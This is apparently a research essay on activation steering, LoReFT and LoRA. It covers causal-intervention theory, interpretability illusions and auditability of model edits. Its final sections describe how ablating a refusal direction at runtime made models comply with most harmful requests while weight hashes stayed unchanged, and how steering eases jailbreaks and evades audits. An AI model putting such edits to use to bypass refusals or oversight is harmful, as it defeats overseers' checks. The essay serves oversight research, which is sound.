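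However, activation edits aren't the only edits whose strength can be set at runtime. A layer with an unmerged LoRA computes Wx + m·BAx, and an engineer can let each request set m, just as Xu and colleagues varied the multipliers of all three of their edits. So this reply does find a gap in the argument, but the gap applies to LoRA as much as to steering.

Values copied from another run are harder to classify. In an interchange intervention, part of the hidden state comes from the same model's run on a second text. For the first run, the copied vector is an input that arrives halfway through. But one could also treat the two runs as a single larger network, made of two connected copies of the model, in which the vector is an ordinary activation. LoReFT, which grew out of this kind of experiment, replaces the copied input with stored weights and a calculation.

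The case is similar if a script reads the conversation and sets c by a rule. People who count the script as part of the system will say that the system now computes its own c, while others will say that c comes from outside. The code is the same either way, so they disagree only about where the system ends.

### Interventions as extra variables

Statisticians and philosophers who study causation have dealt with this boundary for decades. They describe a system as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that determines its value from other variables. They also need a way to represent someone setting a variable from outside the system.

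One way is to draw the intervention as another variable. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, considers a treatment T, such as taking an aspirin, and a response Y, such as how long a headache lasts. He adds a variable F with three values. Two of them force the patient to take the treatment or to go without it. The third, an idle value written ∅, means that nobody intervenes and the treatment depends on whatever it usually does. F has no probability because the decision-maker chooses it. In *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013), such a variable "has the logical status of a parameter, rather than a random variable".

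Dawid credits Judea Pearl with pioneering such variables in 1993, but says Pearl seems to have dropped them soon afterwards, for reasons Dawid finds obscure. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines do something similar in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, where one graph represents either the manipulated or the unmanipulated system, depending on the value of the added variables.

The steering strength c works much like F, with 0 as its idle value. Drawn this way, the steered and unsteered models are two settings of one network, so changing c doesn't replace the original model with a different one. Premise 2 of the argument still holds when an engineer installs the added module, but it doesn't apply to the difference between two requests.

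Dawid's variable also helps distinguish between edits in a way the argument does not. His simplest assumption is that Y depends on T but, once T is known, not on F. For example, an aspirin has the same effect whether the patient chose it or a doctor insisted on it. This assumption is often hard to justify for patients, but it holds by construction for a frozen network and a fixed text. Given the hidden states of all the tokens after layer 8, the later layers compute the same outputs whether those states arose naturally or a hook produced them.

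If an edit stops at a known point in the network, the same hidden states after that point still lead to the same outputs, whether the edit changes weights or activations. This is true of a weight edit confined to layer 8 or earlier. But if someone fine-tunes layers 9 to 32, the same hidden states after layer 8 lead to different outputs. A steering method that acts after every layer also lacks this property.

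### Woodward's outsider

The philosopher James Woodward also represents an intervention as a variable, but he takes more care to keep it outside the system under study. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), an intervention on X must take control of X away from its usual causes, affect the outcome only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of the outcome. Dawid lists Woodward among the writers who see a cause as something one can, at least in principle, manipulate from outside.

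Many activation edits fail these conditions. A steering vector doesn't take control of the hidden state, since h + v still varies with the text as h did. LoReFT overwrites the chosen coordinates, but with Wh + b, which is still computed from the model's own hidden state. A gate that steers only when a prompt mentions weapons fails the last condition, because the mention of weapons also affects the answer in other ways. Copying a value from a run on an unrelated text comes much closer to what Woodward meant by an intervention, at least for the replaced coordinates.

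Calling LoReFT an "intervention" does not settle whether it is separate from the network. When an experimenter switches LoReFT on for a random half of the prompts, the intervention in Woodward's sense is the act of switching it on. Once the trained function is running, it behaves like another mechanism inside the model. The original argument starts from interventions computed from activations, which Woodward's account gives us the least reason to treat as separate from the network.

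### Interventions as replaced mechanisms

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give definitions meant for neural networks. They keep the list of variables fixed and describe an intervention as a change to the mechanisms. For the toy network, whose mechanism is y = 3x, there are three levels of generality:

- A *hard* intervention replaces the mechanism with a constant, such as y = 10.
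- A *soft* intervention replaces it with another function, such as y = x + 5.
- An *interventional* is a rule that takes the old mechanism and returns a new one. "Add 2 to whatever it gives" turns 3x into 3x + 2, and would have turned 4x into 4x + 2.

A steering vector is an interventional of this sort, and so is any Φ that acts on what a layer has computed. On this account, the edited hidden state is the same variable with a new mechanism, so the graph doesn't need a new node. One can still add a node by treating h and Φ(h) as separate variables, and the network will compute the same numbers. Premise 2 therefore depends on how finely one draws the graph. It remains true at the level of single multiplications and additions, which is how I have used "architecture".

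A weight edit is also a soft intervention by this definition, since changing the 3 to a 4 replaces a mechanism, so being a soft intervention does not make an activation edit special. Geiger and colleagues note that interventionals on all the variables include every possible way of turning one causal model into another with the same variables. Complete retraining is one of those ways.

Their definitions do undermine the step from premise 2 to the conclusion. In one of their examples, Y is true if a number X is greater than 5, and a hard intervention fixes Y as true. Y then no longer depends on X, so the arrow from X to Y disappears. Even a textbook intervention can change the graph, and people who study causation still count it as an intervention. An edit can be both an intervention on one network and the construction of another. The argument shows that activation edits are architecture changes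 in the sense that matters to an engineer, but not that they are only architecture changes.

Geiger and colleagues also represent an intervention as an extra variable. Their simplified model of concept erasure has an input, an output and a switch Z, which is 1 if the concept has been erased and 0 otherwise. In the network itself, the same erasure changes a mechanism. They see no conflict between describing the edit as a switch and describing it as a new function, because the two descriptions apply at different levels of detail.

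Because interventionals are so general, Geiger and colleagues look for those that behave like hard interventions. They require that setting two different variables give the same result in either order, and that setting one variable twice leave only the second setting in force. Their example is a rule that sets one digit of a whole number. Changing the tens digit of 472 to 0 gives 402, and then changing it to 5 gives 452, the same result as changing it to 5 at the start. One can therefore treat the tens digit as a separate variable, although the network stores only the whole number.

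A steering vector doesn't meet the second requirement, since adding v twice gives h + 2v. The dial c does, because setting it to 1 and then to 2 leaves it at 2. LoReFT meets the requirement if its matrix W ignores the directions that LoReFT overwrites. In the earlier example, the new first entry was the second entry plus 1, so the edit turned (2, 3) into (4, 3), and repeating it changes nothing. Training doesn't force W to ignore those directions, and most LoReFT edits would change the result if applied again.

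Setting the coordinates along a few fixed directions to given values meets both requirements if different sets of directions are at right angles to each other. After a rotation, those coordinates are some of the entries of the hidden state, and the edit is a hard intervention on them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes interventionals as necessary for treating this case rigorously, where a variable in a simple explanation corresponds to a linear subspace of the activations. A subspace can then count as a variable of the model even though no single neuron stores it.

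## Does an edit confined to a subspace show what the model represents?

Even if a subspace can count as a variable of the model, a successful subspace edit does not necessarily show what the model represents. Interchange interventions do provide evidence of what it represents, with some caveats. LoReFT uses their formula but changes the part that made them informative.

### What a successful interchange is taken to show

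The subspace form of an interchange intervention is, as before,

h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

where s comes from the model's run on another text. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, apply it to GPT-2 Small with sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The model nearly always prefers "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that it does so by avoiding the repeated name, and that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether this name came first or second.

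If one coordinate carries that signal, then copying its value from a sentence that begins "John and Mary" should make the model avoid the first name instead of the second, and answer "John". Researchers look for such a coordinate with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains R to make the copied values produce the predicted answers as often as possible. Makelov and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 for which copying the value produced the predicted answer in 74.8% of cases.

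This is good evidence because the formula uses R twice, first to read the coordinates of s along certain directions and then to write them into h along the same directions. The values also come from the model's own computation on an ordinary text. Success therefore suggests that the coordinates vary with the order of the names and that later layers respond to their ordinary values as predicted.

Researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchanges after which the model gives the answer their hypothesis predicts. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that at 100% accuracy the hypothesis is a faithful explanation of the network *under the set of interventions performed*. Accuracy is usually lower in practice, and they cite about 85% for a simple reasoning task in Alpaca, even on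 examples unlike those used to find the subspace.

### Values the model may never compute

LoReFT replaces Rs with the trained Wh + b. Suppose the name-order coordinate is close to 1 in some sentences and close to −1 in the others. An interchange can only write values near 1 or −1, while LoReFT can write 40 if that lowers the training loss, or a mixture of other features of h unrelated to names. It also reads h through W and writes through R, so the directions it reads no longer have to match the directions it changes.

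DAS also trains on the model's answers, but it can adjust only R, and the values it copies have to work unchanged. LoReFT's training rewards correct answers whatever values produce them, so the loss would be just as low whether the edit used the model's own variable or pushed the model towards the answers in some other way.

Even describing LoReFT as *replacing* coordinates is partly a choice of notation. Dropping −Rh, as DiReFT does, leaves a formula that only adds to the coordinates, h + Rᵀ(Wh + b), but can express the same edits. On four arithmetic benchmarks in *ReFT*, the version without −Rh averages 42.9% on LLaMA-7B and 49.3% on LLaMA-13B, compared with 42.6% and 49.6% for LoReFT. Keeping −Rh but letting R's rows have any length and angle gives 42.4% and 49.0%. These differences are about the size of the standard deviations across runs.

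DiReFT drops both features and scores 40.6% and 48.0%, so the gap is small, as it was on commonsense questions. Even this gap may have little to do with the form of the subspace, because DiReFT's settings came from a separate search, which chose edits at eight layers instead of all of them, while the other variants used LoReFT's settings. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that LoReFT's orthonormal directions are closer to the model's own variables than DiReFT's unconstrained ones.

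When W is removed, so that the trained part is a constant, h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) replaces the coordinates in the subspace with b, while h + Rᵀb adds b to them. Replacing gave 37.1% on the smaller model and 47.4% on the larger, compared with 31.3% and 39.5% for adding. Erasing the old coordinates seems to help a constant edit, but this doesn't show what those coordinates represented.

### A book and a codebook in one vector

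The memorisation tests in *ReFT* use the version of the edit that sets the coordinate along a single direction to a constant, at one layer and only at the last token of the prompt. For LLaMA-7B, this means training 4,097 numbers. Such an edit made the model reproduce up to 2,048 tokens of *Alice in Wonderland*. The 13-billion-parameter model did better on lengths up to 2,560 tokens.

The edit's success doesn't show that LLaMA already had a direction meaning "recite this book" that the edit then found at almost every layer. The models had probably seen the book in training, though. They recovered it much better than a version with its words scrambled, and neither recovered a random sequence longer than 128 tokens, so the edit drew partly on text they had already learned. The random sequences are more useful here, since the models can't have represented them before the edit was trained.

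In another test, each prompt contained a different ID number, and the correct output was a random token assigned to that ID. One trained direction could reliably produce the right token for up to 256 IDs, with near-perfect recall at layer 20 of the larger model. *ReFT* takes this as evidence that the hidden state holds many token identities in overlapping directions, which the trained projection can partly separate.

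The formula makes this interpretation doubtful. The edit sets the coordinate to the same number b for all 256 prompts, so that coordinate no longer distinguishes them. (The paper calls b "input-dependent" in this test, although it had removed Wh to make the edit independent of the input.) The differences between the answers must come from what the edit doesn't change, including the other coordinates of h and the earlier tokens that attention can still read. Training seems to have found a direction and a value that make the later layers turn those differences into the right tokens.

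The capacity is also unsurprising. If the 256 answers are tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, a list of them takes about 480 bytes, and the trained edit takes about 17.5 kilobytes on disk. The trained numbers contain the codebook in the same sense that a small LoRA update could.

Another demonstration in *ReFT* gives a stronger reason to think that subspaces can have separate functions. *ReFT* splits an eight-dimensional subspace in half, then trains one half to continue English text in German and the other to follow instructions. With both halves switched on, the model answered English questions with helpful lists in German, which neither half did alone. The evidence is a few sample answers, but it suggests that parts of an edit can have separate effects that can be combined. But training assigned those effects, and the paper cites similar work on combining weight updates.

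### A part that does more than the whole

Interchange interventions use natural values, but they can still mislead. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 · (first value) + 2 · (second value) + 1 · (third value)

so the output always equals x. The third value carries the input to the output. The first also equals x, but it is *disconnected* because the output ignores it. The second is *dormant*: it is 0 for every input, but it would affect the output if something changed it.

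The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) points equally along the first two values. For x = 1 the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Copying the coordinate along v from the second state into the first adds (2, 2, 0), giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received 5. Although v leaves out the third value, the only one that normally carries the input to the output, the result looks like a perfect interchange. This happens because the edit uses the difference between the inputs in the disconnected first value to change the dormant second value, which then affects the output.

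Many other directions work equally well. Any direction (a, b, c) of length 1 copies the input exactly if (a + c)(2b + c) = 1, and a curve of directions satisfies this. In a search that scores directions only by their outputs, the third value scores no better than the rest of that curve.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The MLP in layer 8 computes an intermediate vector with 3,072 entries and multiplies it by a matrix that returns only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the intermediate vector are disconnected. Earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP in the name task, but DAS found a direction in it that appeared to carry the order of the names.

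They measured how far each edit reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100% leaves the two equally likely, and a larger one makes the wrong name more likely. The "active part" of a direction is what remains after removing its disconnected part.

| What the edit copies | Reduction in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
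| Active part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Active part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the MLP's whole activation vector slightly helped the correct answer, while copying one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's log-odds. If that direction carried the name order in normal use, copying the whole vector should have carried it too. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the edit created a pathway instead of finding an existing one. An alternative explanation is that the MLP contains two representations of the name order that normally cancel, but they call this implausible because similar pairs would have to exist in many MLPs.

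### Discoveries or illusions?

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural hidden states vary along disconnected directions as well as active ones, so a direction that follows this variation will usually have a disconnected part. They don't see why having a disconnected part should count against a direction.

They try the test on the toy network, using the third value, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The active part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). An edit along that vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the faithful direction.

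However, (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of 1. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss worse, but after rescaling, the edit changes the output from 1 to 5, which is the full effect. The active part of the misleading direction v points the same way, so it also gives 5 after rescaling. The corrected test therefore rejects neither direction in this network. This undermines the counterexample but supports Wu and colleagues' wider complaint that the test doesn't reliably identify the misleading cases. The test does better in GPT-2, where the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect and the MLP direction lost most of it.

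The fall in log-odds is evidence against another objection, that an accuracy of 4.2% is a failure to find anything. GPT-2's average log-odds in the task are about 3.5, or 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A 46.7% reduction leaves about 6.5 to 1, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together would change the answer. Log-odds can fall by a large percentage without changing what a model does when the odds start out nearly even, but GPT-2's average odds are far from even. For example, if the correct name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the log-odds fall by about half and the answer stays the same.

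Wu and colleagues' criticism of a separate experiment on factual recall is more convincing. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained one direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only reproduce the answer used to train it. Wu and colleagues say that DAS, like any trained model, needs many training examples and separate test examples. By that standard, the success of the *Alice* vector is also very weak evidence about what LLaMA represents.

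The two groups mostly agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they found accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also traced the signal to the layer's attention step, where no single head could carry it alone. Both groups would look for the name order in the residual stream.

The remaining disagreement is about what the MLP result means. The MLP direction is a real discovery about the network for someone who wants to know which edits can change behaviour, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the model uses on ordinary text. Claims about what a model *represents* are usually about what it uses on ordinary text.

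### Maps that can fit any algorithm

R is a linear map from hidden states to the variables in a hypothesis, and most interpretability research uses maps of this kind. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions it can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a successful match would carry no information.

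A lookup table gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a network answers every question in some set correctly, and its hidden state is different for each question. A table could pair each hidden state with the value that some proposed algorithm assigns to its internal variable. To "set" the variable to another value, the table could replace the hidden state with one from which the rest of the network produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The algorithm would seem to describe the network perfectly, but only because the table supplied the match between them.

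Requiring a linear map rules out such tables, but the requirement has to come from a belief about how models store information. The definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, doesn't include that belief. Without it, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Ostermann and colleagues accept this point but say that steering needs only approximate linear structure, stable enough for edits to work reliably. That is a reasonable defence of steering as a way to adapt a model, but neither it nor LoReFT's linear formula makes a successful edit evidence about what the model represents. Linearity makes an interchange test harder to pass by accident, but LoReFT's memorisation tests show how much training can do with a single linear direction.

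### Steering at the model's own scale

If a steering vector works by restoring something the model naturally computes, the model's own activation should work in its place. Shih and colleagues tested this on changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English words into Spanish in a Llama model. They chose a layer and a steering strength for each task in advance, then used 64 new prompts per model.

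Each prompt had a correct version, with ten worked examples of the task, and a shuffled version, with the same answers beside the wrong questions. The shuffling makes it harder for the model to infer the task. As a reference, the researchers copied the final token's hidden state from the correct run into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models.

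They then compared other edits by the share of that gain they produced, measured in log-odds. A value of 0 means no average gain.

| Edit to the final token at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Transplanting the model's own hidden state at one layer gave less than 2% of the reference gain. The steering vector gave more than half, but its length was 77 times the median difference between the hidden states from the shuffled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times in Llama. It had almost no effect when rescaled to the size of that difference. So the effective vectors weren't restoring the activation the model would have had at that point on the correct prompt.

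This doesn't show that steering vectors can never restore a natural state. The transplant failed too, perhaps because later layers could still read the shuffled examples from earlier tokens. If transplanting the model's own state has no effect at a site, there is little reason to expect a natural-sized steering vector to work there. The task information might be spread over several tokens, or the model might assemble it in later layers. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and one layer per model in this experiment, and chose them because steering worked well there.

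They also tested whether the direction of the large vector mattered by trying other vectors of equal length. In Llama, these gave between −0.316 and 0.085 of the reference gain, while the intended vector gave 0.824, so the effect was clearly specific to its direction. In Qwen, three other directions, taken from the same task or another one, gave between 0.612 and 0.665, which was more than the intended vector gave. A random direction gave only 0.175. The Qwen result shows that comparing a steering vector only with a random direction can make it look more specific than it is.

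### Detecting a concept and producing it

People often choose a steering direction because it detects a concept. For example, hidden states from texts about weddings might lie further along it than others do. The toy network shows why adding more of that direction may not produce more text about weddings. The input can be read perfectly from the network's first value, but changing that value has no effect. Changing the second value has the largest effect of the three, even though it carries no information about the input.

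A result from Xu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, suggests that this gap matters in real models. The average activations for two contrasting sets of texts differ, by construction, along the line that joins them. Steering Gemma with the difference between these averages barely changed its score on a personality test, while a vector trained to change its answers raised the score close to the maximum. The trained vector was far better at producing the trait, but its training did not require it to be good at detecting the trait.

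The steering benchmark *AxBench* (2025) brought this problem to the attention of researchers who use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Researchers label these directions by looking at the texts that activate them, and often hope to steer with them too. *AxBench* reports in its subtitle that "even simple baselines" steer better than sparse autoencoders.

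That verdict may have been too harsh on the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoders can come close to the benchmark's LoRA reference when researchers use labelled examples to select and label the directions. Even when the selection relied only on the parts of the method meant for interpretation, the chosen directions were surprisingly good at producing the concepts in their labels. Poor early results may therefore reflect poor selection or labelling more than a lack of useful directions.

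Scores on *AxBench* also depend heavily on how people train and scale a vector. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, training at varying strengths instead of a fixed one was enough to raise Gemma-2-9B's score from almost nothing to nearly that of their best method. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a direction is unrelated to a concept. Even a high score does little to show that the model uses the direction to represent the concept, especially when the standard to match is a LoRA update, which nobody interprets as a concept.

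### Tests a subspace edit should pass

These experiments suggest tests that a trained subspace edit should pass before anyone treats its directions as variables of the model. These tests don't distinguish activation edits from weight edits. Makelov and colleagues show that copying a value along one direction implies an approximately equivalent rank-1 change to the weights. They use this to explain why Hase and colleagues had found that rank-1 edits can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. The edit may work through a dormant direction, so a weight edit can mislead in the same way as an interchange.

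An edit should also have a *natural scale*, meaning that it changes the model's state by no more than the state differs between ordinary inputs. An interchange always passes this test because it adds RᵀR(s − h), a projection of the difference between two natural states, which can't be longer than the difference itself. LoReFT, steering vectors and LoRA can all fail. LoRA's shift, BAx, is just as easy to measure, and a LoRA update with small shifts would pass.

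Size alone isn't enough to identify a misleading edit. The one in the toy network adds (2, 2, 0), which is half as long as the natural difference, (4, 0, 4). A strict requirement that the edited state resemble one that some input produces would reject edits most people would want to keep. Like the misleading edit, copying only the third value, the faithful one, gives a state that no input produces, (1, 0, 5).

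A random-direction control checks that other edits of the same size and rank do not have the same effect. After the Qwen result, the comparison should also include directions taken from other tasks. For LoRA, researchers could keep A and randomly rotate the columns of B, so that the update stays the same size but writes in different directions. A trained LoRA update would often pass this test, because training optimizes its directions for their effects. Passing shows that the direction matters to the result, but not what the direction means.

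Another test is whether the coordinates that an edit changes predict the concept in the *unedited* model. An interchange reads and writes through the same R, but LoReFT's coordinates still need checking, which researchers could do by training a classifier on Rh alone. For LoRA, they could train one on the layer's ordinary output along the columns of B. The misleading direction v would also pass this test, since its coordinate is always x/√2 and copying it changes the output correctly. Comparing the edit along v with an edit to the whole component, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, can reveal a problem that this test misses.

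Researchers should test the subspace on held-out counterfactuals. This means saying in advance which variable it carries, setting that variable to different values on examples they didn't use to find the subspace, and predicting the answer each time. The puzzle experiment by Shih and colleagues comes closest to this. After they edited the model's current state, changing the next move changed the answer as the rules required. They also copied in the state from a real example where the next step had a different answer. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the copied example's continuation in 20%, so the edit was supplying a state rather than a ready-made answer.

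LoReFT's benchmark scores come from new questions, but not from counterfactual tests, which would set the subspace to a value that should produce a particular *wrong* answer and check whether it does. The *Alice* vector and the codebook could hardly pass such a test, because there is no rule for predicting what another value should do.

A LoRA update could mimic a fixed change, such as always reversing one part of the puzzle's state, if it shifted the hidden states in the right way. But it can't copy whatever value a second text produces, because its numbers are fixed once training ends. A trained LoReFT edit can't do this either, so on this test it belongs with LoRA, although its formula came from the interchange intervention.

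Weight updates can help create the variables that interchanges detect. Before their puzzle experiment, Shih and colleagues used LoRA to train the models to write down the state after each move. They conclude that this training turned the written state into an internal variable that the models read and update. The subspace edit provided the evidence that the models had this variable.

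## What do overseers gain when an edit stays separate from the weights?

After someone edits a model, a safety team, an outside auditor or perhaps a regulator may have to answer for what it does. They need to know which edit is active, switch it off if it causes harm, and work out afterwards what produced a given answer. Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering helps here because an operator can apply, remove or adjust it instantly. To test whether this advantage depends on acting on activations, we can take one edit of each kind and store each in two ways.

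### Two edits, each stored in two ways

Suppose a server adds a steering vector v of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream at every token after layer 8. An engineer can keep v in its own file or fold it into a bias, if the model has a suitable one. Likewise, if someone has trained a LoRA for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix W, the engineer can keep the LoRA's matrices B and A in their own file or merge them into W.

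Overseers can check a weight file by its *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of the file. Changing a single number changes the hash, so anyone who knows the original file's hash can tell whether a copy is identical.

| | Vector added at runtime | Same vector folded into a bias | LoRA kept apart | LoRA merged into W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the weight file match the original's hash? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
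| Switching it off | For any request | By loading the original file | For any request | By loading the original file |
| Changing its strength | For any request | By writing a new file | For any request | By writing a new file |
| What a log can record for each request | Which vector, how strong | Which model file | Which LoRA, how strong | Which model file |
| Inspecting it alone | Directly | By comparison with the original | Directly | By comparison with the original |

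Overseers benefit from an edit staying separate from the weights, whether or not it acts on activations. The runtime and folded versions in the first two columns contain the same vector and give the same outputs, but the runtime version has the same advantages as the separate LoRA, while the folded version has the same drawbacks as the merged LoRA. For example, a developer who steers a model only in pre-release tests can release the original file afterwards, and so can a developer who tests with an unmerged LoRA.

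An overseer who has the original file can undo even a fold or a merge. Subtracting the old bias from the new one gives (b + v) − b = v, apart from rounding. Subtracting W from the merged matrix gives BA, and a standard factorisation then shows its rank and the directions it writes to. Subtraction also recovers the change made by ordinary fine-tuning. *WAQS* (2026) describes the established technique of task arithmetic, in which researchers subtract a model's pretrained weights from its fine-tuned weights, then add the difference to a model, or negate it, as a single edit.

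So whether an edit is separable depends on which files people keep and how they run them, as well as on its mathematical form. But size matters in practice. With 16-bit numbers, v takes 8 kilobytes, while the difference between two 7-billion-parameter models takes 14 gigabytes, which a server is unlikely to switch on and off between requests.

### What a check of the weight file misses

An auditor cannot tell from an unchanged weight file what the server does to the activations. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) removed the direction associated with refusal from three models' activations and then sent the models clearly harmful requests. Without the edit, the models complied with fewer than 5% of these requests. Under each of the two most effective methods, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B complied with more than half. The edits left the weight files, and therefore their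 hashes, unchanged.

One of those methods projects the direction out of the input to every layer and out of every attention and MLP output. An engineer can fold this projection into the weights exactly. The folded model would answer harmful requests just as readily as the model edited at runtime, but its file would no longer match the original's hash, so an auditor could notice the edit more easily. The edit would also be harder to switch off.

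A useful audit of a separable edit has to cover the base file, a hash of the edit's file, the strength and token positions used for each request, and the version of the code that applied the edit. If a gate controls when steering is applied, the log should also record whether the gate opened. An outside auditor still has to trust that the operator's software logs every edit, because the hash of a stored file can't establish that.

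Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering complicates attribution and accountability in deployed systems because operators can apply it dynamically, without updating any parameters. For example, suppose two people send the same medical question to the same model, and only one gets dangerous advice because the server set a higher steering strength for that request. An investigator who later runs the question through the stored model may never see the dangerous answer. With a complete log of the steering, the investigator could apply the same edit and try to reproduce the answer.

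An edit kept separate from the weights is easy to withdraw, but it can also be used briefly and leave no trace in them. This is a good reason to be careful with steering, though the same thing could happen with an unmerged LoRA whose strength varies between requests. A merged edit at least applies to everyone who uses that file.

### What separation costs

An edit kept separate from the weights adds computation at runtime, which merging a LoRA into the weights avoids. *ReFT* measures the delay on LLaMA-7B with untrained LoReFT edits, which is a fair test because the parameter values hardly affect the time. With rank-8 edits at ten layers on the last prompt token, generating 256 tokens took about 0.05 seconds longer. Higher ranks and more layers increased the delay.

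Arithmetic can't account for much of this delay. A rank-8 LoReFT edit needs about 98,000 multiplications, so ten edits need about a million, compared with roughly 7 billion for the model to process one token. Most of the delay probably comes from the software that interrupts the model's normal run to call each edit, and better software could reduce it.

The delay is also small because these edits act only on the prompt. The extra work occurs once, when the model fills its key-value cache, whereas an adapter or an every-token steering vector adds some work for each new token. Methods that compute a new direction from the current activation need even more computation. *WAQS* gives the example of a direction defined as the gradient of a non-linear classifier. The software has to recompute this gradient at every step of generation, which brings back the computation that fixed steering vectors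 were supposed to avoid. Operators who care about speed therefore have a reason to absorb edits into the weights, which overseers have reason to oppose.

Another drawback is dependence on particular software. Sun and colleagues point out that efficient serving systems are usually designed for a fixed computation graph. Ostermann and colleagues add that steering still relies on custom implementations and manual tuning, and call for tools as mature as Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods. An organisation that wants an edit it can log and switch on and off may find a weight edit more practical today, provided that nobody merges it into the base weights.

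### Inspecting a vector doesn't reveal its side effects

The benefit in the last row of the table is smaller than it looks. An overseer can open the file that contains v and learn its direction and size, but the file doesn't list the behaviours that adding v will change.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to list the side effects of steering. They chose 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, concision and refusal, and built a steering vector for each from the difference between average activations. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their intended behaviour. The researchers tested each vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four samples per prompt at each strength, for a total of 1,920 answers per vector. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and the researchers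 estimated how each score changed with steering strength.

In the three models tested, 33–50% of pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22–33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points over the range of strengths that left the text intact. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so these effects aren't just the result of disturbing the model. A single trade-off, mostly between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variance, but roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed it.

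People often try to predict side effects by comparing the new vector with vectors for behaviours they want to protect. If it is nearly at right angles to the refusal vector, for instance, they may assume that it won't affect refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusals. Across all behaviours, the best of their similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

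Similarity between steering vectors can't be enough to predict their side effects, because the angle between two vectors gives the same forecast in both directions, and the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

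Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a change at one layer would propagate to a later layer, using only text from the unsteered model. They then applied classifiers for each behaviour at that later layer. This method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68–78% of the cases it flagged. That isn't accurate enough to replace testing, but it could help overseers choose what to test first. The method also requires the model's weights, so even here overseers aren't really inspecting the edit alone.

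### Which tests catch side effects

The usual test is whether a steered model still does well on general knowledge and reasoning, and Ostermann and colleagues relied on it when they rated steering as specific. Siu and colleagues show why this test can mislead. They used five methods to steer three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured the results on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety and reasoning.

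Their measure of side effects, *entanglement*, is the root mean square of the changes in scores that the edit wasn't meant to affect. For example, changes of 3 and 4 points in two such scores give √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5. Entanglement stayed below 2% for reasoning, but it exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% in the other two models for social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and for moral and political judgements. Individual results were much worse, including a drop of up to 76% on one measure of social behaviour. Steering against hallucination also moved political views, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

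*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found the same kind of gap. Steering typically changed scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by less than 5%, but it made the models easier to *jailbreak*, or trick into fulfilling harmful requests by disguising them. Vectors unrelated to safety can also have this effect. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering a model to answer in JSON, a standard data format, raised the success rate of one automated attack by 6 percentage points to 26%. This is weak evidence by itself, because the increase amounts to only three more successes on 50 test questions. Steering towards compliance raised the rate by 14 points.

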